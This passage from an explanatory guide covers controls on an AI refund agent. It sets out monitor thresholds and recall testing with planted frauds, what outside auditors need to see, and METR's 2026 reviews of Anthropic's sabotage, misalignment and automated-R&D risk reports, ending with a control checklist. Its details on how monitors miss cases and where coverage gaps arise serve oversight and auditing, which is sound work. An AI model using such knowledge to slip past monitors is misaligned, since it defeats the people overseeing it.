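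The first threshold comes from the design. The monitor switches to the fallback at 45,000 dollars, and the payment software allows 1,000 dollars a minute. If the total is 12 minutes old, another 12,000 dollars may already have gone out, bringing it to 57,000. The claim is then false for as long as the delay lasts, although the retailer may not have lost any money.

The second threshold has to allow for chance. A monitor with exactly 95% recall would miss three of 60 planted frauds on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven misses are strong evidence against the claim, while zero misses support it with 95% confidence. With one to six misses, the retailer can't confirm or reject the claim and should plant more frauds before giving the agent more power.

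Indicators test only the claims in the safety case. If the safety case omits the agent that handles exchanges, that agent can lose money while every indicator stays within its threshold. A loss that occurs without any indicator breaching its threshold should therefore lead to a new claim as well as a repair. Managers can also set thresholds too loose to be breached, so the safety case should give the reasoning behind each one.

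### What an outside auditor needs

An audit should judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a stated claim. The auditor's access limits what they can judge, and Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three types. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and internal test results.

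Operational controls mostly require the last type. An auditor of the refund agent could learn a lot without ever seeing the weights, but needs:

- the list of claims, and a list of every system the agent can reach
- counts of sessions and payments from parties other than the retailer
- raw logs, with the checkpoints held outside the company
- complete results of tests and drills, including failures and cancelled runs
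- permission to plant events without warning the staff
- private interviews with the people who answer alerts
- the right to publish conclusions, and to identify any that depend on withheld evidence

METR's 2026 reviews of companies' risk reports show how much access matters. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR received an unredacted report and other materials from Anthropic. It found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned Anthropic's February report, used public evidence and a non-public supplement from Anthropic. The supplement included an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. In both cases, Anthropic supplied the evidence METR had from inside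 the company.

For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who have only the report can notice a missing step in its argument, but they cannot check whether a monitor receives all the traffic the report lists. Someone who read only the February report could not have discovered the fault on the feedback platforms, because Anthropic had left those platforms out of it.

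METR had much better access in other projects. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies let it use their internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote in its June progress report that this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions about risk, but it can redact confidential information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.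 METR could dispute Anthropic's judgement because it had seen extensive private data.

The public cannot repeat that check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, which is much better than publishing nothing. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says could plausibly be read in several ways.

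Anthropic also asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the 24-minute review found one section more reassuring than the full record supported and criticized the complete redaction of an important incident. This is a quick way to compare a report with internal records, but the reviewer was one of the models under assessment, so it cannot replace an outsider. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to require an external review of the report and had not used it.

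### A checklist for the refund agent

An auditor, or a manager about to raise the agent's refund limit, can use the table to distinguish documents describing a control from demonstrations that it works. The retailer needs to record the date of each demonstration and the versions of the model, instructions and tools used, and should repeat the demonstration after any change to them that could affect the result.

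| Control | Document | Demonstrated performance |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A diagram of the systems under monitoring | Last night's session count matches the developer's bill |
| Fraud monitor | The supplier's recall figure | Results of the last 60 planted frauds, by kind, with every miss |
| Response at night | The on-call schedule | Times from planted event to hold, including weekends |
| Suspension switch | A procedure naming who may use it | Time of the last payment after somebody pressed it |
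| Logs | The retention policy | An investigator's reconstruction, compared with a sealed list of steps |
| Spending limit | The design and its calculations | A test run that switched to the fallback at 45,000 dollars |
| Network limits | The list of permitted addresses | Failed attempts to reach other addresses, and the alerts they caused |
| Safety case | A signed argument | Current values of its indicators, and the response to the last breach |
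| Outside audit | A certificate or a favourable letter | Results of the auditor's own planted events, and a list of what the auditor could not see |
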